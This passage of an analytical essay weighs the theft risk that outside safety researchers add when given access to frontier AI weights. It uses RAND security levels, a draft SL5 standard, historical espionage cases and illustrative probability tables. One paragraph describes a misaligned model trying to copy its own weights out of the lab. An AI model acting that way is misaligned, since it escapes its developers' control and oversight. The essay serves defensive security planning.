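| SL4 | No third party may access the weights or the protected servers; checks modelled on a US programme for nuclear weapons staff | Physically separate servers, connected only through specialised hardware | Logs that nobody can edit; an alert for any unfamiliar behaviour |
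| SL5 | Nobody works on the system alone; staff with sensitive material get physical protection and counterintelligence support | A completely isolated network, with outside connections only for critical production uses | Armed guards at all times; frequent, rigorous device inspections |

Under the SL4 ban on third parties, a lab couldn't let even one outside researcher work directly with the weights. The researcher could still send queries through an approved interface. At SL5, people who need more access than that have to work on site, under supervision.

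RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If several layers depend on the same login or administrator, one person can undermine them all. Checks on people therefore have to become stricter along with the technical defences, or an attacker could get past those layers by recruiting one employee.

### Dividing up what people know

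Isolating a weights file on a few servers works well, but researchers need to know techniques to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights, dividing people, information and systems so that each person can reach only what their work requires. The experts they consulted strongly agreed that insights need this protection.

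They illustrate the principle with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on it. In a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. The rules then tighten at each insight security level, RAND's equivalent for techniques of the SL scale for weights:

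- **Level 2:** Chen asks a manager, who approaches the other team's lead. Chen gets a summary instead of the recipe. Only custom and the managers' judgement enforce the rule.
- **Level 3:** Each team's work has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone cleared for the recipe prepares a sanitised summary, and the monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never shared material before.
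- **Level 4:** Two people must approve the transfer. Each team's data has separate encryption keys, so an attacker who takes over all of Chen's team's servers still can't read the recipe. A hidden marker in Chen's copy would identify it if it leaked.
- **Level 5:** The teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and Chen doesn't know who is on the other team. Two people carry the summary across on removable media.

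A spy at level 5 would need a separate operation against each compartment. The scenario shows how the rules are meant to work but isn't evidence that they succeed.

Compartments also change how much risk each additional person adds. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff and ten equally important secrets. If everyone knows everything, 20 outsiders with the same knowledge raise the number of people who could leak any one secret by 2%. If the lab splits its staff into ten groups of 100, each knowing one secret, and puts all the outsiders in one group, the number who could leak that group's secret rises by 20%. But the outsiders can leak only one secret instead of ten. The group's security officer has good reason to worry about them, even though the lab as a whole is much safer than it would be without compartments.

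Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions start to interfere with work at level 3. At level 4, staff face strict travel policies, reviews of their publications and social media, and a duty to report relationships. Level 5 bans remote work on insights and may require people to live on site. It also limits access to people cleared by a single country, which would exclude many of the researchers the labs now employ. No one may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

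The experts agreed that these measures would be expensive but disagreed about when they would be worth the cost. Of the study's 20 workshop participants, only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so they could judge the security benefits better than the damage to research.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

RAND's benchmarks are suggestions. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading labs, has started to turn the highest level, SL5, into formal requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft, came out in March. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

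The draft gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custodian of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The lab also interviews people at the top two levels and their references. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs, which many academics would find hard. The lab rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

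Only custodians may enter the protected areas without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and staff at the second-highest level, needs a custodian beside them throughout. Two authorised people must also be present at all times. If each of the 20 outside researchers spent ten hours a week in a protected area with one escort, they would take up 200 hours of custodians' time a week, or five full-time jobs. The lab would probably run out of escorts before it reached any formal limit on visitors.

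Work that needs direct access to the weights, including interpretability research, has to run in an enclave that accepts only tested and digitally signed code. The draft bans interactive coding there, so researchers couldn't try an idea, look at the result and immediately change the program.

Operations on the weights need two people's approval, and at least one of the two must be a custodian. This helps a great deal, but it doesn't make headcount irrelevant. Suppose each custodian independently has a 1% chance of working for a spy service in a given year, and any two corrupt custodians could act together:

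| Custodians | Chance that at least one is corrupt | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 33% | 6.1% |

Requiring two people cuts the risk by a factor of about 11 with 20 custodians, but only about five with 40. Doubling the group more than triples the chance of a corrupt pair, because the number of possible pairs rises from 190 to 780. A lab that relies on a two-person rule therefore has a particular reason to keep the group small.

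Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited because a company can't search government records or intelligence files. They leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help, how to screen people who aren't US citizens, and whether privacy laws in states such as California would allow the monitoring they want. Gekker and colleagues suggest that government agencies could give AI companies unclassified information about how foreign states target their staff, and labs could design their own systems similar to security clearances.

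Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead the task force, was sceptical of copying government practice. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft came out, Thiergart (2025) said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She added that government clearances were too slow and that many of the labs' technical staff were not US citizens. The draft's graded levels are meant to provide some of the same protection without those drawbacks, but no lab has yet shown that it can work at full speed under them.

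### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, tried to keep a secret among far more people than any AI lab employs. About 130,000 people worked on it at its peak and around half a million over the whole war. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each of them to know only what their job required. Most of the workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned what their work was for only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

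Historians have identified at least five Soviet spies at the Manhattan Project's American sites. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The fifth, George Koval, worked at Oak Ridge and later in Dayton, Ohio. Fuchs and Hall volunteered to spy. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design.

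Five known spies among half a million people is one in 100,000, but four of the five worked at Los Alamos, which employed only a few thousand people, about 1% of the workforce. If 4,000 people worked there for two and a half years, that is one new spy per 2,500 people per year. This is close to the middle estimate of one in 1,900 for people with access to a frontier model, which was based on the record of American spies. The agreement may be partly luck, because the Soviet Union was a wartime ally and had many sympathisers among Western scientists.

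The compartments probably protected much of the project. A worker who turned dials at Oak Ridge couldn't have told a spy how the bomb worked. But Los Alamos was more open, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought the scientists needed to talk to each other to solve the design problems. Many of the people most useful to a spy service could therefore learn about one another's work.

Fuchs also moved between compartments. He worked on uranium enrichment in New York before he joined the bomb designers at Los Alamos, and he passed on information about both. Koval checked for radiation, which took him into many buildings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' level 5 rules would make it harder for one person to gather information from several compartments, because they restrict moves between top compartments and may require a cooling-off period.

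Fuchs is also the project's closest parallel to an outside researcher. He came with a British delegation that sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos, and Groves relied on British assurances about their loyalty. One spy in such a small group is a much higher rate than among the Americans there, although a single case can't establish a pattern. A lab that accepts a university's or a non-profit's word about its researchers would be taking a similar risk. Still, the project would have lost valuable help if Groves had refused the delegation. One of its members, James Tuck, suggested the explosive lenses that the plutonium bomb used to compress its core.

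### What Edward Snowden could reach

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, gave journalists a large number of secret documents in 2013. He had worked as a system administrator, maintaining computers and moving files, so he could open material from programmes unrelated to his work. A congressional committee later said he took about 1.5 million documents, a figure he disputes.

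The NSA had strict compartments on paper, but an administrator's permissions cut across many of them, so more people could reach a document than were cleared to read it. A lab that counts only the researchers on a project likewise misses the staff who run the servers.

The NSA responded with a two-person rule for administrators and a plan, announced by its director, Keith Alexander, to replace about 90% of its roughly 1,000 administrators with automated systems. But in 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully applied the two-person rule. The same year, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had taken material home for about 20 years. Agents seized some 50 terabytes of data, many times the size of a one-terabyte model. An AI company would probably also find it hard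 to cut privileged access, since the NSA struggled to do so even after such a public failure.

### Does breadth of access matter more than headcount?

The worst damage in these cases came from trusted people with broad access. RAND's examples of human intelligence operations follow the same pattern. Robert Hanssen worked for the FBI, Kim Philby was a senior British intelligence officer, and Marcus Klingberg was deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research. All three held trusted positions, unlike a visitor with a narrow task. On this view, a lab reduces its risk less by turning away 20 people with query accounts than by limiting its administrators' permissions.

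That objection is largely right about today's labs. One administrator who can open all ten compartments exposes as many secrets as ten researchers who can each open a different one. Until recently, ordinary engineers at OpenAI could search much of the company's research. Narrowing their access would probably have protected more of it than refusing a few outsiders.

The security team can reasonably reply that access can only be narrowed so far before people can't do their jobs, and after that, reducing the number of people is one of the few options left. Famous cases also over-represent spies with broad access, because they became famous for the damage they caused. Hall was 19 and Greenglass was a machinist, yet both gave the Soviet Union useful information about the plutonium bomb.

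A second spy can also make the first more valuable by confirming their reports. Soviet scientists had to consider whether Fuchs's information was a deliberate deception, and Hall's independent account of the same design helped reassure them. The same would apply to algorithmic insights, since a rival might hesitate to spend a fortune testing a stolen technique that only one person had described. Confirmation matters much less for weights, because a thief can check a stolen model by running it.

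### Outsiders also find flaws

Keeping people out also creates security risks, because some of them would have found weaknesses. The Manhattan Project came close to a serious accident for this reason. Because Groves restricted what each group knew, staff at Oak Ridge didn't know enough about nuclear chain reactions to store enriched uranium safely, and nobody there realised it until the physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos. Oppenheimer then sent Richard Feynman to explain the danger.

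RAND's benchmarks also require labs to bring in outsiders. An SL2 lab needs an outside security review, and an SL3 lab has to hire an elite external team to attack its systems. That team gets the system's design, its code and employee credentials, and can ask for more access if that would let it test something else. An SL4 lab needs outside testers with experience of foreign intelligence services. So RAND advises labs to cut the number of people with access, but also to give a few outsiders more access than most safety researchers would request.

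Recent evidence suggests that this kind of testing works. In October 2026, an outside test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, led OpenAI to close gaps in its monitoring.

The security team could answer that a lab needs only a few such testers and can vet them well. Hacktron's researchers found a way into OpenAI's code without any special access. These are good reasons not to admit 20 people to look for holes in the network, but safety researchers mostly look for problems in the model, which a network specialist may not notice.

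Those problems can affect theft risk too. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers didn't intend, as a kind of insider threat because it might try to copy its own weights out of the lab. A researcher who discovers that tendency before the model gets access to sensitive systems helps protect the weights. Suppose the 20 researchers add 0.5 percentage points to the risk of exfiltration but have a 10% chance of finding a problem that accounts for six points of it. If the lab fixes whatever they find, their work reduces the risk by an average of 0.6 points, slightly more than they add. If the lab doesn't act on their findings, it bears the added risk without that reduction.

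## How the added risk varies with security level and attacker

The risk that the 20 outside researchers add depends on who wants the weights and how well the lab can already stop them. The table below covers labs from SL2 to SL5 and three classes of attacker: crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), standard state operations (OC4) and top-priority state operations (OC5).

RAND doesn't attach percentages to its levels, so the baselines are assumptions. SL5 can reasonably be read to mean that a top-priority state operation would fail 80% to 90% of the time over two years. The midpoint leaves a 15% chance of success, which the table uses as the baseline wherever the attacker's class matches the lab's level. The table uses 60% for an attacker one class above the lab's level, 90% for two classes above, and 98% for three. It uses 5% for an attacker one class below and 1% for two classes below. All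 the figures cover two years and assume that the attacker has decided to try.

The chance that any one researcher becomes a working route in those two years, q, is 0.1% for criminals, 0.2% for a standard state operation and 0.4% for a top-priority one. These numbers are also invented. They are higher for states because a state can recruit and coerce people as well as hack them. For now, q is the same at every security level, as if every lab let the researchers use their own laptops. The added risk is the chance that the existing routes all fail multiplied by the chance that at least one researcher's route works.

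| Lab | Criminals and insiders (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 60% baseline, 0.8 points added | 90%, 0.4 added | 98%, 0.2 added |
| SL3 | 15%, 1.7 added | 60%, 1.6 added | 90%, 0.8 added |
| SL4 | 5%, 1.9 added | 15%, 3.3 added | 60%, 3.1 added |
| SL5 | 1%, 2.0 added | 5%, 3.7 added | 15%, 6.5 added |

At SL3, SL4 and SL5, the added risk is highest for the strongest attacker that the lab can usually stop. That attacker is good enough to exploit a researcher but usually can't get in any other way. Weaker attackers are worse at exploiting a researcher, and stronger ones can usually get in without one.

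This pattern depends on how fast q rises. At SL4, moving from a standard to a top-priority state operation doubles q, but the chance that the attacker would otherwise have failed drops from 85% to 40%, so the added risk falls slightly. If q were the same for every attacker, the added risk would be highest for criminals at every lab.

### The four levels in turn

An SL2 lab isn't built to stop insiders. Outside researchers add 0.8 points to the risk of theft by a well-funded criminal gang, because the gang would otherwise have failed 40% of the time. They add half as much for a standard state operation, which would have failed only 10% of the time, and almost nothing for a top-priority operation. Even so, RAND's SL2 measures include disabling guest accounts whenever possible and setting strict rules for remote work, so a weak lab still has reason not to hand out unneeded accounts.

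An SL3 lab usually stops criminals, so a researcher's unmanaged laptop matters more to criminals. RAND groups gangs with insiders because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. An outside researcher could steal out of a grievance, or a gang could steal their password. A lab that has met only half of the SL3 requirements, say by hardening its network but not watching for insiders, would have a baseline risk above 15%.

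Eight of RAND's 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for gangs and other attackers below OC4 but feasible for states at OC4 or OC5. This is why the SL3 lab's baseline rises to 60% for a standard state operation. The researchers still add 1.6 points, because the state is also twice as likely as a gang to succeed through one of the researchers.

For a top-priority operation against an SL3 lab, the researchers add 0.8 points. Most of the public argument is about this case, because security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Some other companies also aim mainly to stop criminals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that its security is sufficient against "a motivated non-state actor". For models it rates as high-risk, Microsoft promises protection from most cybercrime groups and insiders. A company that does no more than meet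 such a goal leaves open the routes that states use.

Without the researchers' help, criminals succeed 5% of the time at SL4, so an extra 1.9 points raises their chance of success by more than a third. A standard state operation gains 3.3 points because the lab has closed most of the routes the operation would usually use. A top-priority operation already succeeds 60% of the time, but it gains nearly as much because the researchers could enable it to succeed in some of the cases where it would have failed.

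At SL5, the 20 researchers triple the criminals' chance of theft, from 1% to 3%. They raise a standard state operation's chance from 5% to nearly 9%, and a top-priority operation's from 15% to over 21%. This last increase cancels a good part of the protection the lab gained by moving up from SL4.

The figures for the strongest labs and attackers are the most speculative. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and on what attackers up to OC3 can do, but they disagreed much more about higher security levels and state attackers.

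### Stricter rules for outsiders

The SL4 and SL5 labs in the first table have rebuilt their data centres to guard against foreign spies but still let outside researchers use their own laptops. A real SL4 lab would have stricter rules. RAND already expects an SL3 lab's suppliers to be about as secure as the lab itself, and a lab could require the same of outside researchers.

Suppose the rules halve q at SL3, cut it to a fifth at SL4 and cut it to a tenth at SL5. The baselines stay the same, and the researchers now add:

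| Lab | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0.8 points | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| SL3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| SL4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| SL5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With strict rules, the added risk no longer climbs steeply with the lab's security level. Against a top-priority state operation, 20 researchers add 6.5 points of risk at an SL5 lab with lax rules and 0.7 points at one with strict rules. The same 20 researchers add 0.8 points at an SL3 lab with lax rules, slightly more than at the SL5 lab with strict rules.

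The standard for outsiders therefore affects the added risk about as much as the lab's own security level does. Lowering the baseline from 90% to 15% means a thief's existing routes fail 8.5 times as often, so each researcher adds 8.5 times as much risk. Cutting q tenfold slightly more than offsets that increase. The SL5 lab could admit about 200 researchers under the strict rules for the same added risk as 20 under the lax rules.

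At a secure lab, exempting even one researcher from the rules can substantially increase the risk the group adds. If 19 of the researchers follow the SL5 rules but an eminent professor insists on using a personal laptop, the group adds 1.0 point instead of 0.7, an increase of almost half.

A tenfold cut should be easy for researchers who only send queries, because a hijacked query account rarely leads to the weights, but it would be much harder for researchers who have to run code on the weights. Vetting alone is unlikely to achieve it against a state that can pay or threaten people after they pass, so most of the reduction would have to come from limiting what researchers can access.

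Where a researcher lives could matter too. RAND warns that organisations based in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home will find it much harder to protect their weights. A researcher who lives in such a country presumably has the same problem, since the authorities could demand their laptop. The lab might have to ask that person to work from its offices or accept narrower access than other researchers.

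### More than one thief

"They could break in anyway" treats theft as something that happens once. In practice, a gang and a state might both want the weights.

Suppose a gang and a state both try to steal the weights from an SL3 lab with lax rules for outside researchers, and neither one's success affects the other's. The researchers raise the chance that at least one attacker succeeds from 91.5% to 92.3%, or 0.8 points. But they raise the expected number of thefts by about 2.5 for every 100 such labs, because the gang's chance of success rises by 1.7 points and the state's by 0.8. Measuring only whether the weights are stolen at all therefore misses about two-thirds of the additional thefts.

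A second theft can do harm that the first didn't. A state spy service would probably keep a stolen model to itself and use it for espionage or its own research. A criminal gang might use it to attack hospitals, sell it to other gangs or post it online, where nobody could withdraw it. If the state had already passed the model on, the gang's theft would add little harm. A theft by a state can also raise the chance that criminals get the model, because they could steal the state's copy without breaking into the lab.

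The added risk also depends on how likely each attacker is to try. Top-priority state operations are rare, so many labs may never face one. If the chance of an attempt within two years is 80% for a gang, 50% for a standard state operation and 20% for a top-priority one, the researchers add 1.3, 0.8 and 0.2 percentage points of risk respectively at an SL3 lab with lax rules. Under those guesses, a lab that considered only top-priority state operations would miss most of the added risk.

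There may also be many gangs. RAND notes that its feasibility scores are for a single operation and that the chance of at least one success is higher with many attempts. If ten gangs each have an independent 2% chance of stealing the lab's weights, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. All ten can also target a researcher's laptop, so a lab that estimates q for one gang will underestimate the danger from criminals as a whole.

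### Thefts that happen sooner

A 90% baseline chance of theft over two years is about 9% a month, if the monthly chance is constant. At that rate, there is a 75% chance that the weights haven't been stolen after three months. Twenty outside researchers can therefore make a theft happen sooner, even if it would probably have happened eventually.

The next table follows the SL3 lab facing a top-priority state operation, with lax rules and researchers who keep their access throughout.

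| Time since the researchers got access | Chance of theft by then without them | Points they add |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 0.7 |
| 6 months | 44% | 1.1 |
| 12 months | 68% | 1.2 |
| 24 months | 90% | 0.8 |

The added risk rises at first and then falls, because some of the thefts the researchers make possible in the first year would have happened through another route in the second year. The two-year figure of 0.8 points doesn't include those earlier thefts.

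Whether an earlier theft matters depends on how long the model stays valuable. In this example, the researchers bring the theft forward by about 11 days on average, which would seldom matter. But that average assumes the same chance of theft every month, which a real operation doesn't have. If a state needs 18 months to get through the lab's network and the lab replaces the model after a year, the state would end up with an outdated model. A recruited researcher who could hand over the weights in two months would give it the model while it was still the lab's newest. So a state that is almost certain to succeed within two years could still have almost no chance of stealing this model in time without the researcher.

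An early theft also gives defenders less time. If an unreleased model is good at finding software flaws, its owner might want a few months to warn the makers of vulnerable software. A thief who gets the model during those months can exploit the flaws before anyone has fixed them. So a lab that grants access before release should estimate the baseline for that period, which could be far lower than the two-year figure.

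### Access that outlasts an upgrade

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. RAND thinks some of the measures for the highest security levels could take years to put in place, and advises labs that need to reach several levels quickly to start on the slow measures while they are still finishing the easier ones.

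Researchers admitted while a lab's security is poor can add more risk once its security improves, if their access stays the same. At SL3 with lax rules, 20 researchers raise a top-priority state operation's chance of a successful theft by 0.8 percentage points. If the lab reaches SL5 without changing their access, they raise it by 6.5 percentage points over the next two years.

The obvious remedy is to give access agreements an expiry date. An open-ended agreement made at SL3 might still be in force when the lab reaches SL5, whereas a three-month one will almost certainly have ended. The lab could also end all outside access automatically at every major upgrade, so that researchers have to reapply under the new rules. That would be a nuisance for long projects, but someone would have to decide again whether to grant access. Employees' old permissions need to be limited in the same way.

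Cancelling an account doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it to get inside. According to RAND, most advanced attackers stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A state that took over a researcher's account while the lab was at SL3 could have hidden a second way in before the account expired, and might still have access when the lab declares itself SL5. The same is true of a state that got in through an old server, so the lab would have to search for intruders during the upgrade whether or not it had ever given outside researchers access.

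### Rival labs

A thief may want a model with certain abilities and not care who made it. If two labs have similar models, the thief's chance of getting one depends mostly on how well the easier target is protected.

Suppose one lab is at SL5 with lax rules for outsiders, a rival with an equally good model is at SL3, and a state mounts a top-priority operation against each. Before the SL5 lab admits the 20 outside researchers, the state has a 91.5% chance of getting at least one of the models. Admitting them raises the SL5 lab's own risk by 6.5 percentage points but raises the chance that the state gets at least one model by only 0.7 points. A government worried about the state's abilities would care mostly about the 0.7-point increase, while the SL5 lab's shareholders might care more about the 6.5-point increase.

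If the rival publishes its weights, the state can download them, and the researchers add nothing to the state's chance of having a model that good. RAND likewise sees no value in securing individual copies of a model that is already public.

A state that can run only one top-priority operation will presumably target the weaker lab. The stronger lab then faces fewer attempts, and its outside researchers add to its risk of theft only if they make it the easier target. That could happen under lax rules, for instance if a researcher approaches the state and offers to sell a copy.

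The rival's weak security is a weak reason to accept the added risk if the two labs' models aren't alike. The 20 researchers want access to unreleased models, which may be months ahead of any others or have an ability that no other model has. Anyone using the rival's baseline would need to know how good the rival's unreleased models are and how badly it protects them, and labs publish little about either.

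By the same arithmetic, one lab's upgrade achieves little by itself. With both labs at SL3, a state that targets both has a 99% chance of stealing at least one model. If one lab moves to SL5, the chance falls only to 91.5%. If both do, it falls to 28%.

Google DeepMind's safety framework, in the version METR quotes, similarly recommends SL2 for models that cross its first thresholds for helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. It adds that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". This is a sensible description of the problem, but it also lets each company wait for the others to act.

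Anthropic has taken a similar position on slowing down AI development. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company commits in its stock market filing to taking in embedded evaluators (outside experts who work within the company) but says the other measures have to apply across the industry. If that reading is right, Anthropic thinks a company can accept outside access even if its rivals don't. It would still need strict rules for those evaluators, because a rival's weak security doesn't protect Anthropic's own weights.

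Outside researchers account for a larger share of the risk if labs raise their security together. Once both labs in the example are at SL5, 20 researchers under lax rules at one of them add 5.6 percentage points to the state's chance of getting either model, up from 0.7 when the rival was at SL3. A lab that had justified those rules by its rival's weaker security would have to change them.

### Repeating "a little more changes nothing"

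The claim that outsiders add little theft risk at a weak lab may be true each time someone makes it, but relying on it repeatedly can still lead to a bad result. A lab can use it to justify admitting 20 researchers, then hiring a new contractor, then using a supplier with poor security, and then delaying the replacement of an old server.

Suppose an SL3 lab makes ten such decisions, each as risky as admitting the 20 researchers under lax rules. A top-priority state operation's chance of success rises from 90% to only 95.5%, so the argument still holds quite well against that attacker. But a gang's chance doubles from 15% to 30%. And if the lab later spends heavily to bring its original routes up to SL5 but leaves the ten exceptions in place, the state's chance falls only to 62%, rather than the 15% it would reach without them.

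The same reasoning can lead a lab to fix nothing. Suppose there are ten independent routes to theft, each with about a 21% chance of working over two years. Together they give a baseline risk of about 90%. The table shows how that risk changes as the lab closes them.

| Routes closed | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 87% |
| Five | 68% |
| Nine | 21% |
| All ten | 0% |

The first repair lowers the risk by less than three points, and the last lowers it by 21. A manager who judged each repair on its own might reject the first and never reach the valuable ones. An argument that made the 20 researchers look harmless would also make the first repair look pointless, and rejecting the repair on that basis would be a mistake. The lab has to judge its repairs together, and it should judge its exceptions the same way.

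*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that this sort of drift could happen. The study scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria and found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If each company accepts a little more risk because the others have, standards can weaken across the industry without anyone deciding to weaken them. Some companies had also weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. The study assessed written policies, so actual practice could be better or worse.

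A fixed limit on risk would make drift easier to notice, but the companies mostly don't have one. Stelling and colleagues report that all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

A lab could limit outside access based on the risk it would add at the security level the lab plans to reach, rather than at its current level. Suppose a lab at SL3 is aiming for SL5 and lets outsiders add at most one percentage point to a top-priority state operation's chance of theft at SL5. Twenty researchers would add 6.5 points at that level under the lax rules and 0.7 under the strict rules, so only the strict rules would meet the limit, which applies even while the lab is still at SL3.

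This could be too cautious for a lab that is still years from SL5, since the lab would turn away useful research now to avoid a risk that arises only later. The lab could make an exception for access that ends well before the upgrade. It would still have to include all its current exceptions when assessing the risk from gangs it can already stop, because that risk exists today.

### Refusing outsiders while hiring hundreds

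A lab makes the opposite mistake if it refuses the 20 researchers because SL5 requires very few people near the weights, while it operates at SL3 and adds employees every day. The number of people near the weights may well matter, but employees count toward that number too.

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is a net gain of about 208 people a month, or 20 every three days.

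OpenAI has also been hiring heavily. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), based on public job boards, lists 749 open roles on 21 August 2026. The whole company had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 later that year, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. A job advert may lead to several hires or to none, so 749 is only a rough guide to the company's growth.

Most of the 4,360 people Anthropic added don't work near the weights. Suppose one in 20, or 218 people, gets access as deep as the outside researchers would have, and that vetting and managed laptops make each of them only a tenth as likely as an outsider under lax rules to become a route for theft. At an SL5 lab facing a top-priority state operation, the 218 employees would add 7.1 points to the risk, and 20 outsiders under lax rules would add 6.5. A lab that considered the outsiders' 6.5 points unacceptable would have trouble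 defending the employees' 7.1. If the outsiders followed the same rules as the employees, they would add only 0.7 points.

One reasonable answer is that the lab needs its employees more than the researchers, because employees build the products that pay for everything else. That may be right, but it is a claim about what people are worth to the company. The lab should then weigh the value of the safety research against its risk instead of treating security as a reason to stop the discussion. Outside research also has public value that doesn't appear in a company's accounts, so the lab may undervalue it.

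The lab can also say that some of its new employees reduce the risk. Hiring former intelligence officers who know how spy agencies recruit people may well protect the weights better than keeping the headcount smaller. Some outside researchers also reduce the risk, if the lab acts on the problems they find.

A lab's most convincing reason for refusing outside researchers is that it keeps its best model in a separate, much more secure system that few employees can use. Company headcount is then a poor guide to how many people can reach the weights. A lab with 5,300 employees and 25 people inside that system could consistently refuse to add 20 outsiders to the 25. It would be inconsistent only if it kept adding employees to the system with less scrutiny, or if it cited the system's strict limits to refuse researchers who had asked to query the model from outside the system.

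People who want the researchers admitted can misuse the hiring figures too. Rapid hiring shows that the lab isn't applying SL5 standards to itself, but it doesn't make the outsiders less risky to admit. If 218 new employees near the weights are too many, adding 20 outsiders makes the problem slightly worse, and the lab's best response might be to restrict the employees' access as well.
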